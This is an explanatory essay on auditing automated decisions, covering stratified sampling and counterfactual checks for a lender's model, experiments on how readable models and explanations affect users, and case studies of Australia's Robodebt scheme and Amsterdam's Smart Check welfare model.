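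In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the applications into groups and draws some from each. Here the auditor could take 50 from the hospital chain and 250 from everyone else. The 50 would contain about 20 errors, and the chance of finding none is practically zero. To estimate the error rate for all decisions, the auditor weights each group's rate by its real size, which gives 40% × 0.005 + 0% × 0.995 = 0.2%. The unweighted rate, 20 out of 300 or 6.7%, is too high because the hospital chain is overrepresented in the sample. The drawback is that finding no errors in the 250 decisions from everyone else supports an upper limit no lower than 1.2% on that group's error rate.

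The method works only if the auditor thinks of the right groups. For the lender, these might include employers, document formats, versions of the network, loan officers and applicants close to the 40% limit. Cheating is also easiest when a group is small. In one dataset that Godinot and colleagues tested, the smallest protected group made up 8% of the cases, and the chance of catching a manipulation was very small even with 50 canaries.

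### Working through the sampled decisions

The auditor first replays each sampled decision. A match shows only that the software would make the same decision again, so a person then reads the income, debts and starting date from the stored documents. That person should write down each figure before seeing the software's, because someone who expects a certain number can easily misread a blurred scan to match it.

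A lawyer needs to check each version of the rules against the law only once, not for every case. A solver can help check numerical limits, but not whether the 12-month condition is necessary and proportionate to the loan.

Next, the auditor reruns the sampled applications with one fact changed. If replacing only the employer's name changes 12 of 300 decisions, the name can affect about 4% of decisions, even if it appears in none of the explanations. The auditor can also test what the lender told applicants. If the lender promised an applicant approval at payments of €840 and 12 months in work, rerunning the application with those figures should produce an approval.

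Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access and methods an auditor had to interpret an audit properly. "We found no discrimination" means much less after 400 test inputs than after a search of the full log. The report should therefore also give the sampling method, the errors and the resulting limits. For each error, the lender should search its log for other cases with the same cause. In the hospital example, it would have to reread 500 payslips and reopen all the wrong refusals, including those outside the sample. The auditor can then draw a new sample to confirm the repair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a firm can change its model for the worse after an audit, so one audit is not enough.

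### Experiments on readers

Several of these steps depend on people noticing when something is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps them do so. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how much the model added to the price for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly all the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

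In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact version. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

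The third experiment asked people for their own estimates before showing them the model, and the clear model no longer did any harm. In the fourth, a clear model again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. A lender could likewise flag unusual applications and have officers write down a provisional view before they see the software's result.

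The participants were members of the public looking at one simple model, so the results may not hold for trained auditors. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see that it overvalued bathrooms and design the misleading apartments around that flaw, which would have been much harder with an opaque model. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for weaknesses more than someone who must approve one case after another.

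Written rules can be hard to use as well. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) studies policies that determine who can open which files in Amazon's cloud. Anyone with the right training can read them, but exceptions inside prohibitions make their combined effect hard to work out. Its tool, PolicySummarizer, derives an exact pattern that describes all the files a policy opens. For one short policy, the pattern was more than 4,000 characters long. A language model then shortens the pattern, and the tool counts how many file names match both versions. If the versions differ by more than the user allows, the tool returns the exact pattern.

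Forty-one graduate students and software engineers tried two tasks, first with the raw policies and then with the tool. One was to audit a policy that allowed far more than it seemed to. The other was to compare two policies that looked different but had the same effect.

| Sub-task | Correct with raw policy | Correct with tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
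| Give an example outside the intended folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Recognize that the change opened nothing new | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Recognize that the change closed nothing | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

On the last and hardest sub-task, accuracy rose from 39% to 93%. The improvement on the second sub-task could be due to chance. Everyone worked without the tool first, then used it on policies they had already seen, so some of the gain probably came from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have produced at most about 28 or 29 correct answers on the hardest sub-task, which still leaves a large effect. However, a solver could have proved directly that the two policies were equivalent, and the study covered only two scenarios.

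Leaving details out of an explanation can also help. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught just under 100 people to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with an explanation derived from a logic program, then classified six new ones without help. One group read full explanations. For a second group, the researchers removed details that made no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. A third group read explanations that grouped equivalent details, such as "water or mud" for the habitat, and a fourth read explanations with both changes.

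Grouping made people more accurate, with or without removal. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who got both changes answered faster than those who got full explanations. Confidence hardly changed. The evidence is modest because the groups had between 15 and 44 members and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance.

The lender could apply this to its letters by leaving out conditions that every applicant meets, such as being an adult, but it should keep those conditions in the log. Saribatur and colleagues define a detail as irrelevant only for a given set of cases, and an auditor may be looking for the first case outside that set. If a 17-year-old got a loan, for example, the auditor would need to see the age check in the trace.

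### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that almost anyone could follow. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2016, the agency that paid them used software to compare the income people had reported with tax office records, which often gave only an annual total. If someone did not supply payslips, the software divided that total by the number of fortnights and assumed the person had earned the average in each one.

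In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A man is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives $6,500. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half of the year. The software averages his $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 a fortnight. At that income his benefit would have been $50, so the software bills him for the other $450 for each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, a total of $5,850, although he owes nothing.

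The rule was simple enough for welfare lawyers and journalists to explain the flaw soon after the scheme expanded. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so the scheme continued for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that year that the system calculated debts accurately from the information the agency held. The Ombudsman called for clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

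The royal commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023 called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It said government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The government did not concede this until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

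Because the rule was readable, recipients who still had their payslips could show where the calculation went wrong, and lawyers could state the legal objection in a sentence. Readability did not help people who had lost their payslips, and it could not make the government follow its own lawyers' advice. An audit that only replayed decisions would have passed the scheme, because the software applied its rule as designed. Comparing a few dozen averages with real payslips would have exposed the false incomes, and comparing the rule with the legislation would have stopped the scheme before any letters went out.

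### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam was far more careful. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more applications that it should reject, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later examined the resulting model, Smart Check. It was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each fact on a readable curve and adds up the scores. It used 15 facts about applicants, such as their income, assets and housing, none of which stated their gender or ethnic background. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation, but did not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes how one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

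The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants.

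To judge whether the model was fair, the city had to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

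Non-Dutch citizens did worse on the first three measures and Dutch citizens on the fourth. An imperfect model cannot equalize all four if one group has more applications worth investigating. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch citizens were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing process, in which staff chose whom to investigate, had been less biased against these groups.

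The city then gave more weight to training cases from people with a Western nationality, and less to the others, among applications worth investigating. It did the opposite among applications not worth investigating. In a new test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew on the third measure. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach.

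In the summer of 2023 the city used Smart Check on all new applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch citizens, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it was giving up on the model.

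Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations partly to a threshold that was too low, because problem cases were much more common in the training data than in real life. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may include few wrongly flagged people in any one group, so chance may have played a part.

The readable design let the city check which facts the model used and show staff which ones had led to a flag, but it could not show whom the model would wrongly flag. A curve for housing may look sensible and still affect one nationality more than another, and the curves contain no information about who will apply next year. The city found the bias by comparing flags with the results of investigations for each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. The trial without consequences, the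 short pilot and the decision to stop protected most applicants.

The city also gave Lighthouse Reports code and documents in response to a records request. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual cases, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic splits. The journalists had to trust those totals, but nothing suggested that anyone had adjusted them. Although the model was readable, the records were incomplete. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce how it had originally split the cases into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report. Storing a list of the cases in each set would have prevented the first problem.

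The public Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use. However, the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.
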